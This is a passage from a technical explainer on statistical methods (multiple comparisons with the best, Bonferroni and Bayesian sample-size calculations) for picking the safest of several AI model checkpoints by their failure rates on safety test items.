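**The critical constants.** The developer retains candidate $i$ if its observed rate is no more than $c_i$ standard errors above that of any rival. The constant $c_i$ has to be large enough to protect $i$ if it is the safest. The hardest case is the one in which all the candidates are equally safe, so $c_i$ is the solution to

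$$P\big(Z_i-Z_j\le c_i\,s_{ij}\ \text{ for every } j\ne i\big)=1-\alpha,$$

where the $Z$s are normal errors with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This equation generally has no convenient formula, but a computer can solve it by simulation. For twenty unrelated and equally noisy checkpoints the answer is the 2.63 of Dunnett's test. The constants don't depend on $n$.

**The lower bound on power.** Let $\delta_i$ be the true gap between candidate $i$ and the safest one. Power is the probability that

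$$\hat p_i>\min_{j\ne i}\left(\hat p_j+\frac{c_i\,s_{ij}}{\sqrt n}\right)\quad\text{for every } i \text{ with } \delta_i\ge\delta.$$

The minimum (a maximum in the original, where high scores are good) makes this hard to calculate, because any rival might be the one that eliminates $i$. Artman and colleagues avoid it by counting only the cases in which the truly safest candidate, $b$, eliminates every clearly worse one:

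$$\text{Power}\ \ge\ P\left(\hat p_i-\hat p_b>\frac{c_i\,s_{ib}}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ for every } i \text{ with } \delta_i\ge\delta\right).$$

The full procedure eliminates every candidate that $b$ eliminates, so the true power is at least as high as this bound. The bound also avoids the flaw in the equality test, because a result counts as a success only if the safest checkpoint has beaten every clearly worse one, so mistakenly ranking it below one of them can't add to the power.

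**The sample size.** Write $E_i$ for $\sqrt n\,(\hat p_i-\hat p_b-\delta_i)$, the luck in the comparison between $i$ and $b$. This is a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $s_{ib}$, whatever the value of $n$. A little algebra turns the condition for discarding $i$ into

$$\sqrt n> X_i,\qquad X_i=\frac{c_i\,s_{ib}-E_i}{\delta_i}.$$

So $X_i$ is the square root of the number of items that would have been just enough to discard candidate $i$, given that amount of luck. To discard all the clearly worse candidates, $\sqrt n$ must exceed the largest $X_i$. The sample size for 80% power is therefore the square of the 80th percentile of the largest $X_i$.

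The computer finds the percentile by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random numbers many times and counting the results:

1. The developer supplies $\Sigma$, the assumed gaps, $\delta$, $\alpha$ and the desired power.
2. The computer solves for the constants $c_i$.
3. It draws thousands of sets of errors $E_i$ and records the largest $X_i$ from each set.
4. It takes the 80th percentile of those values and squares it.

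The power for a given $n$ comes from the same draws: it is the share in which the largest $X_i$ is below $\sqrt n$.

For the twenty checkpoints, each of the nineteen $X_i$ has a mean of 31.7 and a standard deviation of 12.0. The mean corresponds to about 1,000 items, which would give any one of the worse checkpoints an even chance of being discarded. But the largest of the nineteen is usually much higher. Its 80th percentile is about 57, so the developer needs about 3,250 items per checkpoint.

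The free program smartsizer does these calculations. R-universe's *Using the smartsizer Package* gives an example with six uncorrelated candidates, each with a variance of 1, in which five trail the best by 0.5. The program recommends a sample size of 114 for 80% power. Power rises steeply around that size, from 26% with 50 observations to 72% with 100 and 93% with 150. In another example, three candidates trail the best by 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, and the program recommends a sample size of 347. The closest candidate to be discarded largely determines the sample size, so discarding only the one that trails by 0.2 would take almost as many observations.

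### Evidence from simulations and an alcohol trial

Artman and colleagues tested their rule on simulated trials, with 1,000 trials for each sample size. In one design with four regimes, the goal was to exclude two that trailed the best by 0.5 and 0.62. Excluding both in 80% of trials took 400 to 450 patients. But when they gave the rule an *identity* covariance matrix, which sets every variance to 1 and every correlation to zero, it predicted that about 100 patients would be enough, roughly a quarter of the number needed.

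The rule worked well when the covariance matrix was right. In a second design, with five regimes, the predicted power closely matched the simulated power, and the trial needed about 500 patients. A simplified matrix, which replaced groups of similar entries with their averages, gave almost the same answer. The planner therefore needs good estimates of the typical variance and correlation, but not of every entry.

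Part of this problem is easier for pass-or-fail tests, because the failure rate determines the variance. But the developer can still guess the wrong failure rate. If the checkpoints fail 10% and 12% of the time instead of 2% and 4%, the results are much noisier, and detecting the same two-point gap takes more than three times as many items. A pilot test of a few checkpoints on a few hundred items each would usually prevent a mistake that large.

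If all the candidates have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$, the variance of a difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Artman and colleagues prove that power then rises with $\rho$ and falls with $\sigma^2$. Testing all checkpoints on the same items can raise $\rho$ and so reduce the number of items needed.

They also applied the rule to EXTEND, a completed trial of 250 people with alcohol problems. Everyone first took naltrexone, a drug that blocks some of the pleasure of drinking. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a lenient or a strict definition of treatment failure, based on the number of heavy drinking days. People who met their definition either switched to a behavioural treatment or added it to the drug. The others either continued with the drug alone or added telephone support. The two definitions and the two options for each group made eight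 regimes, which the researchers compared by patients' alcohol craving scores.

The result depended on the method used to estimate each regime's average score. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) weights each patient to correct for the chance of receiving their sequence of treatments. The augmented version (AIPW) also uses other patient information to reduce noise. MCB excluded two of the eight regimes with AIPW, both more than two points worse than the best, and none with IPW.

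Artman and colleagues then calculated the power to exclude every regime that was at least two points worse than the best:

| Estimator | Power with 250 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| IPW | 27% | 717 |
| AIPW | 46% | 482 |

The trial was much too small to do this reliably by either method. AIPW, the better estimator, reduced the necessary enrolment by a third, which the paper attributes to AIPW's smaller standard errors. But the two calculations aren't quite comparable, because the one for IPW had an extra regime to exclude. In the published scores, three regimes trailed the best by at least two points under IPW, and only two did under AIPW.

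Both sample sizes are probably also too low. The calculation treats the observed gaps as the true ones, but the winner's curse probably exaggerates the lead of the regime that came first. The two-point threshold also came from the results, since it was chosen to examine the two regimes that MCB had already excluded. A developer planning a new test should choose $\delta$ before seeing any scores and be wary of treating gaps from a small pilot as exact.

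### The calculation for checkpoints, step by step

A developer can get a slightly cautious answer for the twenty checkpoints without simulation by using the Bonferroni inequality, which appears in the statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST. By this inequality, the chance that several statements are all true is at least 1 minus the sum of their individual chances of being false, however the statements are related.

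1. **Find the noise in one comparison.** On one item, the variance of the difference between the safest checkpoint and a worse one is $0.02\times0.98+0.04\times0.96=0.058$.
2. **Divide the error level.** The safest checkpoint has nineteen rivals, any of which might appear to beat it. Dividing 5% by 19 gives 0.263% for each comparison. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 2.790 standard deviations with that probability, so 2.790 is the critical value.
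3. **Divide the allowance for missed discards.** With 80% power, the developer accepts a 20% chance of failing to discard at least one of the nineteen. Dividing by 19 gives 1.053% for each, which corresponds to 2.307 standard deviations. Each worse checkpoint must therefore have almost a 99% chance of being discarded.
4. **Add the two values.** The observed gap has to be more than 2.790 standard errors, even if bad luck makes it 2.307 standard errors smaller than the true gap. The true gap must therefore be at least $2.790+2.307=5.097$ standard errors.
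5. **Solve for the sample size.** Setting $0.02=5.097\sqrt{0.058/n}$ gives

$$n=\frac{5.097^2\times0.058}{0.02^2}\approx3{,}770.$$

In general, for $k$ checkpoints and a permitted chance $\beta$ of missing at least one discard (20% here),

$$n=\frac{\big(z_{\alpha/(k-1)}+z_{\beta/(k-1)}\big)^2\,\big[p_b(1-p_b)+p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{\delta^2},$$

where $z_x$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $x$. With the same failure rates, different numbers of checkpoints give these results:

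| Checkpoints | Critical value | Value for power | Items per checkpoint | Items in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.645 | 0.842 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 2.790 | 2.307 | 3,770 | 75,400 |
| 100 | 3.288 | 2.875 | 5,510 | 551,000 |

For twenty checkpoints, Bonferroni's inequality gives a sample size about 16% higher than the 3,250 from the simulation method. All nineteen comparisons involve the safest checkpoint, so if it happens to do badly, the developer may fail to discard several rivals at once. Bonferroni's inequality counts each of those failures separately and so overstates the risk. It also gives a larger sample size in the six-candidate example from R-universe, about 133 instead of 114.

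Adding some extra items is a sensible precaution because the calculation assumes that every verdict is right, and a judge's mistakes can make the observed gap smaller than the true one. The calculation also assumes that failure counts are roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable when the safest checkpoint is expected to fail about 75 times but not when it is expected to fail only twice. *Bayesian Set of Best Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Sample Size Determination* (Artman, Ertefaie and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for pass-or-fail outcomes that does not assume normality.

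### The effect of more candidates

Going from 20 checkpoints to 100 increases the items needed per checkpoint by only 46%. Even 1,000 checkpoints would need only about 8,000 items each. The increase is small because the tails of the normal distribution thin out very quickly. Dividing the 5% error level by 19 raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.790, and dividing it by 99 instead raises it only to 3.288.

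Tseng and Shao (2012), in *Sample Size Growth with an Increasing Number of Comparisons*, worked out the rate of growth for tests that use Bonferroni's correction. For a large number of comparisons $M$,

$$n\approx\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{M}{\alpha},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference. The sample size therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their interest was in genetics, where a study may test more than 100,000 genetic markers, but they note that formulas of the same form apply to comparisons of two proportions.

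Their formula holds the power of each comparison fixed, whereas the checkpoint calculation requires all the comparisons to succeed together. The required sample size therefore grows about three times as steeply between 20 and 100 checkpoints, though still roughly logarithmically. If the developer accepted an 80% chance of discarding each worse checkpoint, the test would need about 1,910 items per checkpoint instead of 3,770. On average, it would then remove about fifteen of the nineteen worse checkpoints and leave four for a later round.

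As the number of checkpoints increases, the total number of tests grows much faster than the number of items per checkpoint, because every new checkpoint needs its own tests. A hundred checkpoints take over seven times as many tests as twenty. Including every checkpoint in the comparison can therefore require many more tests, even though saving checkpoints more often during training takes few extra resources.

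### Choosing the smallest gap that matters

The sample size is far more sensitive to $\delta$ than to the number of candidates. Like halving the noise, halving the gap takes about four times as many items. With failure rates the increase is a little smaller, because a checkpoint that fails less often also has less noisy results. For twenty checkpoints, the safest of which fails 2% of the time, the Bonferroni calculation gives:

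| Failure rate of the others | Gap | Items per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5 points | 45,700 |
| 3% | 1 point | 12,700 |
| 4% | 2 points | 3,770 |
| 6% | 4 points | 1,230 |

These figures are for the most demanding case, in which all the other checkpoints trail the safest by exactly $\delta$. Real checkpoints will usually be more spread out, and those that trail by more than $\delta$ are easier to discard. Those that trail by less don't count towards the power, because the developer has decided in advance that it doesn't matter much whether they are discarded.

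The natural way to choose $\delta$ is by how much harm the extra failures would do. If a million conversations a month resemble the test items, each additional percentage point in the failure rate means 10,000 more failures a month. That may be tolerable for rude replies but unacceptable for usable advice on making a weapon. A developer who tests for both should probably set a separate $\delta$ and sample size for each, instead of relying on one overall failure rate.

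When the budget fixes the number of items, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect. With 1,000 items for each of twenty checkpoints and a failure rate of 2% for the safest, this effect is about 4.6 percentage points at 80% power. The test will therefore reliably discard only checkpoints that fail more than three times as often as the safest. If a gap of two points matters, the developer should do this calculation before spending the budget, and either reduce the number of candidates or get more items.

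The right sample size also depends on how the developer will use the result. Rose, Laber and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Size Calculations for SMARTs*, require the chosen regime to be within a given tolerance of the best with high probability, rather than requiring the trial to discard all the worse regimes. They present evidence that such guarantees often don't need impossibly large trials, although many people in their field apparently believed they would.

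For a developer who will release only one checkpoint, showing that it is close to the safest may be more relevant than ruling out all the others, and it takes fewer test items. As in Bechhofer's approach, the margin only has to be within the tolerance. With twenty checkpoints and failure rates near 4%, about 1,300 items per checkpoint give 95% confidence that the one with the fewest failures is at most two percentage points worse than the safest. Discarding all nineteen worse checkpoints with 80% power takes about two and a half times as many.

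An even smaller test can be enough just to pick the right checkpoint. If the safest checkpoint fails 2% of the time and the rest fail 4%, testing each checkpoint on roughly 640 items gives the safest an 80% chance of having the fewest failures. But the developer could not tell from those results alone whether the pick was right.

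## Adapting the method to rare pass-or-fail outcomes

The calculations so far treat an observed failure rate as a draw from a normal distribution, but serious misbehaviour may be too rare for that approximation. If the safest checkpoint fails 0.2% of the time and is tested on 1,000 items, it will fail twice on average and has a 13.5% chance of not failing at all.

### Where the textbook assumptions fail

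Textbook MCB assumes that every candidate's score has the same variance, but a checkpoint that fails 4% of the time has nearly twice the variance of one that fails 2%. A pooled standard deviation is then too high for the safest checkpoints and too low for the worst.

In the earlier example of five checkpoints, pooling gave a margin of 1.9 percentage points for every comparison. Using only the variances of checkpoints A and C reduces the margin between them to about 1.65 points. C's failure rate is 1.6 points higher than A's, so C only just stays in the retained set. Pooling is cautious when all the failure rates are below 50%, because the safest checkpoint and those closest to it then have the smallest variances. The drawback is a larger retained set, and adding one very bad checkpoint widens the margin for all the others. The sample-size rule avoids this by using a separate standard deviation,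 $s_{ij}$, for each pair.

Failure counts are also whole numbers, which matters when they are small. Suppose twenty checkpoints all fail 0.2% of the time, and each is tested on its own 1,000 items. The pooled margin is about 5.3 failures, and the checkpoint with the fewest failures nearly always has none, so the others are usually discarded only if they have at least six. The risk of discarding any particular checkpoint is therefore about 2%, below the 5% that the developer was willing to accept. The guarantee holds, but using the full 5% would let the developer discard more of the worse checkpoints.

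The normal approximation is worst when a test has no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the simple 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if there were no uncertainty about the checkpoint's failure rate. With a true failure rate of 0.2% and 1,000 items, the simple interval contains the true rate only 86% of the time, and nearly all the misses come from tests with no failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured such errors on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating averages as normally distributed in large samples.) They drew the true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so most were far from the extremes. Even so, with 100 questions the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

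The *bootstrap*, which estimates noise by repeatedly resampling the observed results, doesn't solve the problem. If a checkpoint passed all 1,000 items, every resample will also contain 1,000 passes, so the estimated noise will be zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, for small pass-or-fail evaluations, plain bootstrap intervals contained the true value 82.5% of the time on average and 16.6% in the worst setting, compared with 95.3% and 90.8% for Wilson intervals. A Wilson interval contains the true rates that are compatible with the observed count, given the noise each rate would produce. For no failures in 1,000 items, it runs from 0% to 0.38%.

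The normal approximation can also be inaccurate for comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint fails none of its 1,000 items and another fails three. A one-sided normal test gives a p-value of about 4%, which is just significant. But if the two checkpoints are equally safe, each of the three failures is equally likely to come from either, so the chance that all three come from the second is one in eight, or 12.5%. *Fisher's exact test* calculates the p-value this way, without a normal approximation.

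### Difference, ratio or odds

Statisticians commonly compare two failure rates in three ways. The *difference* subtracts one rate from the other, and the *ratio* divides them. The *odds ratio* divides their odds, where a failure rate of $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, the number of failures per pass. Statisticians often work with the natural logarithm of the odds, called *log-odds*, because it can take any value, while a rate must stay between 0 and 1.

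| Safer checkpoint | Other checkpoint | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2 points | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 points | 2.0 | 3.50 |
| 40% | 40.2% | 0.2 points | 1.005 | 1.008 |

The checkpoints rank in the same order on all three, but a gap can be large enough to matter on one and too small to matter on another. A developer who sets $\delta$ at one percentage point will ignore the gap between a checkpoint that fails 0.9% of the time and the safest, which fails 0.1% of the time, although the first fails nine times as often. If the developer instead cares about any ratio above 1.4, separating rates of 0.002% and 0.003% will take an enormous test, although they differ by only ten failures per million conversations.

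For rare failures, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of failure rates. Its main advantage is that it shows the same relative gap whether we count failures or passes. With failure rates of 2% and 4%, the second checkpoint fails twice as often, but its pass rate is only 2% lower in relative terms. The odds ratio is 2.04 for failures and 1/2.04 for passes.

Software users can easily mix up the scales. *SMARTbayesR* (Artman, 2021) is the manual for a free statistics package that lets the user calculate power with log-odds ratios, log ratios or differences. The manual's examples use log-odds ratios and a threshold of 0.2, which is the gap between failure rates of 50% and 55%, or between 0.2% and 0.24%. If the user switches to differences and leaves the threshold unchanged, 0.2 means 20 percentage points.

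The difference in failure rates is usually the best scale for judging how much safety is at stake, because it converts directly into extra failures per million conversations. But it can be misleading if dangerous prompts are much more common in the test than in real use. Suppose only one real conversation in a hundred resembles the test, and the checkpoints never fail in the rest. A difference of two percentage points on the test is then only 0.02 percentage points in use, but the ratio of the failure rates is the same in both. A developer can choose the smallest difference that matters in use, convert it to the equivalent difference on the test, and plan the sample size from that.

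### A Bayesian version of the procedure

Artman and colleagues published a version of MCB for binary outcomes in 2020 that does not rely on normal approximations, either in the analysis or in the power calculation. It is *Bayesian*: it starts from a *prior*, which describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and uses the data to turn this into a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. They designed it for medical trials that compare treatment regimes, but it is simpler for checkpoints with separate items:

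1. **Find each checkpoint's posterior.** The uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After $x$ failures in $n$ items, the posterior is a *beta distribution*, $\text{Beta}(1+x,\ 1+n-x)$.
2. **Draw possible rates.** The computer draws, say, 10,000 failure rates from each posterior and converts them to log-odds of passing, $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, so that high is good.
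3. **Compare with the front-runner.** The front-runner is the checkpoint with the best average rate. In each draw, the computer subtracts the front-runner's log-odds from every rival's. A negative result means that the rival is worse in that draw.
4. **Rank the draws.** For each rival, the computer ranks its 10,000 results from lowest to highest. Each draw then has one rank per rival, and the computer records the highest of them.
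5. **Set the upper limits.** Let $r$ be the value that 95% of these maximum ranks do not exceed. Each rival's upper limit is its own $r$-th lowest result.
6. **Form the retained set.** The developer discards every rival whose upper limit is below zero.

Using each draw's highest rank makes the limits hold simultaneously, because a draw lies within every rival's limit exactly when its highest rank is at most $r$, which is true of 95% of draws. Ranks also make rivals with different amounts of noise comparable. With twenty equally noisy checkpoints and plenty of failures, $r$ is at about the 99.6th percentile. In a normal distribution that is 2.63 standard errors above the mean, the same as Dunnett's critical value, so the Bayesian and classical procedures discard practically the same checkpoints.

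The Bayesian procedure also works when the front-runner has no failures. Suppose five checkpoints are tested on 1,000 items each and fail 0, 2, 3, 7 and 12 of them. A rival with $x$ failures is worse than the front-runner in a share of draws very close to $1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{x+1}$.

| Failures in 1,000 | Posterior chance of being worse than the front-runner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (front-runner) | Retained |
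| 2 | 87.5% | Retained |
| 3 | 93.8% | Retained |
| 7 | 99.6% | Discarded |
| 12 | 99.99% | Discarded |

With four rivals, $r$ always falls between the 95th and the 98.75th percentile. A rival is ruled out if it is worse than the front-runner in more than that share of draws, so these five results don't depend on the exact value of $r$.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the same beta posteriors for comparing two models. In their simulations, intervals from these posteriors had excellent coverage at every sample size, for both differences and odds ratios, while Fisher's test was too cautious. To explain this caution, they cite Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis whose prior is as unfavourable as possible to the conclusion. If the first checkpoint has no failures and the second has three, the uniform prior gives a 94% chance that the second is worse,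 and the prior implied by Fisher's test gives 87.5%.

The uniform prior affects the results more when failures are rare. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one pass to each checkpoint's results. This hardly matters with 75 failures, but it changes a comparison of two failures with four into one of three with five, which makes the checkpoints look more alike. A developer who expects very low failure rates could use a prior that favours them, but should choose it before seeing the results and check whether another reasonable prior would change the retained set.

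### Power from simulated studies

Artman and colleagues calculate power by simulating the whole study. The planner supplies assumed success rates, a sample size and the smallest gap that matters. The computer generates an artificial dataset, runs the full analysis on it, and records whether the analysis ruled out every candidate worse than the best by at least that gap. It repeats this many times, and power is the share of datasets in which all those candidates were ruled out. If power is too low, the planner tries a larger sample.

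They applied their method to ENGAGE, a trial of adaptive treatment for alcohol and cocaine dependence. The analysis of that trial has a step that checkpoints don't need. The trial's design has two first treatments, and people who don't respond to the first may receive either of two follow-ups. This makes six treatment sequences and four complete regimes. If a share $s$ of people respond to the first treatment, a regime's success rate is

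$$\theta=s\,p_{\text{responders}}+(1-s)\,p_{\text{non-responders}}.$$

The computer draws $s$ and each sequence's success rate separately, then combines them. Two regimes with the same first treatment share the draws for its responders, so the calculation includes the correlation between the regimes.

Each sequence's rate can be drawn separately because each sequence has its own group of people. If each checkpoint likewise gets its own random set of items, the posteriors, the maximum ranks and the simulated power carry over unchanged. If all the checkpoints get the same items, their results are no longer independent, because items that are hard for one checkpoint tend to be hard for the others. Separate beta draws ignore this, which usually makes the limits too wide. Bowyer and colleagues still consider separate posteriors a reasonable and easy option for two models on the same questions,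 but they prefer a model that includes the correlation because its intervals are narrower.

Artman's package covers three trial designs, with four, six or eight regimes, so a developer with twenty checkpoints will have to program the steps above. This takes only a few lines of code because there are no treatment sequences to combine.

### Picking a single winner

Statisticians studied how to choose among pass-or-fail candidates long before MCB existed. Sobel and Huyett (1957), in *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations*, considered a manufacturer who wants the production process with the highest share of good units. The manufacturer tests $n$ units from each process and picks the process with the most good units, breaking ties at random. This is Bechhofer's indifference-zone approach applied to binary outcomes, with $d^*$ as the smallest lead that matters and $P^*$ as the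 required probability of picking the best process.

To guarantee this, Sobel and Huyett looked for the true rates that make the right choice hardest. All the other processes should trail the best by exactly $d^*$, because any that trail by more are easier to beat. Except in very small samples, the best and the rest should also lie on either side of 50%, where binary outcomes are noisiest. The sample size is then approximately

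$$n\approx\frac{B\,(1-d^{*2})}{d^{*2}},$$

where $B$ depends only on the number of processes and on $P^*$. For four processes and a 90% chance of picking the best, $B$ is 1.50, so a difference of five percentage points takes 601 units per process. For ten processes it takes 890. They also proved that for large numbers of processes, $n$ grows roughly with the logarithm of that number.

This worst case is far too pessimistic for safety tests, in which nobody expects failure rates near 50%. Sobel and Huyett offered an alternative for experimenters who roughly know the rates. With four processes, the general rule requires 850 units per process for a 95% chance of picking the best when its success rate is five percentage points above the others. If the experimenter knows that the best process succeeds about 95% of the time and the others about 90%, 239 units per process are enough.

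The reduction in sample size is much greater when failures are rare. Suppose one checkpoint fails 0.2% of the time and nineteen fail 0.4%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of picking the safest. Extrapolating the general rule to twenty candidates gives about 495,000 items per checkpoint, but about 6,000 are enough when the calculation uses the actual failure rates.

The second figure comes from an exact formula that Sobel and Huyett used for small samples. Rewritten for failures, it gives the probability that the safest of $k$ checkpoints wins as

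$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} f_b(j)\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{i}\frac{1}{1+i}\,f_w(j)^{\,i}\,\big[1-F_w(j)\big]^{k-1-i}.$$

Here $f_b(j)$ is the chance that the safest checkpoint fails exactly $j$ items, $f_w(j)$ is the same chance for one of the worse checkpoints, and $F_w(j)$ is the chance that a worse one fails $j$ items or fewer. The inner sum covers the cases in which $i$ worse checkpoints tie with the safest and all the others fail more items. In a tie with $i$ worse checkpoints, the safest is chosen $1/(1+i)$ of the time.

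Ties are common when failures are rare. With 1,000 items for each of the twenty checkpoints, there is about a 29% chance that at least one of the nineteen worse checkpoints has no failures. The safest checkpoint can then at best tie with it. According to the formula, the developer will pick the safest checkpoint only about 23% of the time.

Sobel and Huyett stated three assumptions that safety tests can easily violate: all observations are independent, each process has a fixed probability of success, and nobody mistakes a success for a failure. They also assumed that the experimenter must name a winner and can't ask for more testing. MCB doesn't require the experimenter to name a winner, but an MCB test designed to discard all nineteen worse checkpoints needs many more items.

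### The price of rarity

The conservative formula for twenty checkpoints uses 5.097 standard errors for 80% power. Applying it to failure rates of 0.2% and 0.4% gives

$$n=\frac{5.097^2\,(0.002\times0.998+0.004\times0.996)}{0.002^2}\approx38{,}800$$

items per checkpoint, or 776,000 in all. That is about ten times as many as for 2% and 4%, even though the worse checkpoints fail twice as often as the safest in both cases.

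Both plans are large enough for the safest checkpoint to fail slightly fewer than 80 times. When failures are rare, the formula simplifies to

$$n\,p_b\approx5.097^2\,\frac{R+1}{(R-1)^2},$$

where $p_b$ is the safest checkpoint's failure rate and $R$ is the ratio of the others' rate to it. The left side is the number of failures to expect from the safest checkpoint. It depends only on the ratio, so the developer needs a certain number of failures, and they take longer to collect when they are rare.

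| Safest | Others | Items per checkpoint | Expected failures of the safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 3,770 | 75 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 38,800 | 78 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | 390,000 | 78 |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 12,900 | 26 |
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 4,830 | 10 |
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 1,530 | 3 |

The easiest way to shrink the test is to accept a larger ratio between failure rates. Detecting checkpoints that fail three times as often as the safest takes only a third as many items as detecting those that fail twice as often. This is reasonable for minor faults, but when a failure could kill people, even a small absolute difference in failure rates may justify the larger test.

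Harder prompts can also reduce the sample size. If they raise the failure rates of two checkpoints from 0.2% and 0.4% to 2% and 4%, the test needs about a tenth as many prompts. But the developer then has to assume that the checkpoint that does best on these prompts is also the safest in ordinary use. A checkpoint that learned to resist a particular style of attack could do best on such a test without being safer elsewhere, so the harder prompts should represent the situations in which failures occur.

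A third possibility is to record more than a pass or a fail. Sobel and Huyett noted that testing whether a product survives for a fixed time discards the exact times of failure. Similarly, reducing a graded harm score to pass or fail discards information about near misses. The graded scores could separate the checkpoints sooner, provided that near misses indicate a higher risk of serious failures.

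### When to simulate instead of using the formula

The formula is adequate for the first three rows of the table, because counts near 75 are close to normally distributed. Simulating binomial counts is better for the last two rows, where the safest checkpoint is expected to fail only ten or three times. A reasonable rule is to simulate whenever the safest checkpoint's expected number of failures is below about twenty.

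The simulation follows the same steps as the power calculation of Artman and colleagues, but each simulated dataset consists of one binomial count per checkpoint. It requires no answers from any model, so 10,000 repetitions take seconds. If the true power is 80%, the power estimated from that many repetitions has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

For the last row of the table, exact binomial calculations give a noticeably smaller sample size than the formula. Suppose the developer discards a checkpoint when its failure rate exceeds another's by more than 2.790 standard errors, estimated from the two observed rates. With the formula's 1,530 items per checkpoint, the power is about 96%, and about 1,150 items would be enough for 80%. The formula overestimates the sample size here because it treats the margin as fixed. When a worse checkpoint happens to fail less often than expected,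 its estimated noise also falls, which narrows the margin and makes the checkpoint easier to discard.

The error can also go the other way, depending on the test. For two checkpoints with failure rates of 0.2% and 1%, the formula gives about 1,150 items per checkpoint for 80% power. With that many items, the one-sided normal test would have about 84% power, but Fisher's exact test only about 76%. The simulation should therefore use exactly the procedure that the developer will apply to the real results, including how it handles ties and checkpoints with no failures.

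The developer should also simulate the case in which all the checkpoints are equally safe, to find out how often the procedure discards a particular one. This risk doesn't depend on the checkpoints' true scores when the data are normal with known noise, but with failure counts it depends on the common failure rate. The developer should therefore try several plausible rates and make sure the risk is at most 5% at each.

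## Testing all checkpoints on the same items

The sample sizes so far are for tests in which each checkpoint gets its own random items. Developers more often run all their checkpoints on one fixed test, which is usually better for comparing them because no checkpoint can score worse just because it got harder items. The developer also has far fewer items to write. But the checkpoints' results are no longer independent, so the margins and sample sizes have to change.

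### Discordant items

Suppose checkpoints A and B answer the same $n$ items. An item is *discordant* if one checkpoint passes it and the other fails it. Only discordant items help decide which checkpoint is safer, because the rest count equally for both.

Score an item +1 if only A fails it, −1 if only B fails it, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap between the two failure rates, $g=p_A-p_B$. Squaring the scores turns every discordant item into 1 and leaves the others at 0, so the average squared score is the share of discordant items, $q$. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

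$$\text{variance}=q-g^2,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{q-g^2}{n}}.$$

If $p_{AB}$ is the share of items that both checkpoints fail, then $q=p_A+p_B-2p_{AB}$. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$q-g^2=p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\,(p_{AB}-p_A\,p_B).$$

The first two terms are the variance when the checkpoints are tested on separate items. The bracket is the *covariance*, the amount by which shared failures exceed what chance would produce. Checkpoints from one training run usually tend to fail the same items, which makes the difference between their measured failure rates less noisy.

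Two checkpoints with failure rates of 2% and 4% would both fail 0.08% of the items by chance. If they share no failures, the variance of the per-item difference is 0.0596 instead of 0.058, an increase of under 3%. So when failures are rare, testing both checkpoints on the same items can raise the variance only slightly, and it may lower it a lot.

Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. When two models have equally noisy scores, the proportion saved equals the correlation between those scores. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the paper's own formula makes it a half.)

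### Shared items in the sample-size rule

The rule of Artman and colleagues already allows for correlated candidates through the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With separate items the covariances are zero. With shared items they are

$$\Sigma_{ij}=p_{ij}-p_i\,p_j,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of items that checkpoints $i$ and $j$ both fail. Estimating $\Sigma$ is simpler than in a medical trial, where one patient's history fits only some of the treatment regimes. Here every item has a verdict for every checkpoint, so the developer can count the shared failures in a table with one row per item and one column per checkpoint.

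Artman and colleagues conjecture that, in large samples, power rises with correlation even outside the equal-variance case they proved. In their calculations, an inferior candidate's correlation with the best one also seemed to matter more than its correlation with another inferior one. The lower bound on power suggests why, because it includes only the comparisons with the safest checkpoint, $b$, and the noise in each is $s_{ib}$. The correlation between two bad checkpoints affects only how often the developer keeps both.

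For twenty checkpoints with failure rates of 2% for the safest and 4% for the rest, the Bonferroni calculation required 5.097 standard errors. That number is still valid, because Bonferroni's inequality holds for any correlation. Only the variance changes:

| Failures that each rival shares with the safest | Variance of a difference | Items, 2% against 4% | Items, 0.2% against 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
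| No more than chance | 0.0580 | 3,770 | 38,800 |
| Three-quarters of the safest's failures | 0.0296 | 1,920 | 19,500 |
| All of the safest's failures | 0.0196 | 1,270 | 13,000 |

(The variances are for 2% against 4%.) In the middle row, the safest checkpoint and the one compared with it both fail the same 1.5% of items, and the test takes 38,400 answers instead of 75,400. The developer has to write only 1,920 items instead of 75,400.

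The last row slightly overstates the number of items needed. If the safest checkpoint fails only items that the other checkpoint also fails, then every discordant item is a failure by the other checkpoint, and an exact binomial calculation for 2% against 4% gives about 870 items. But a developer shouldn't plan on the failures overlapping so completely.

### How much overlap to expect

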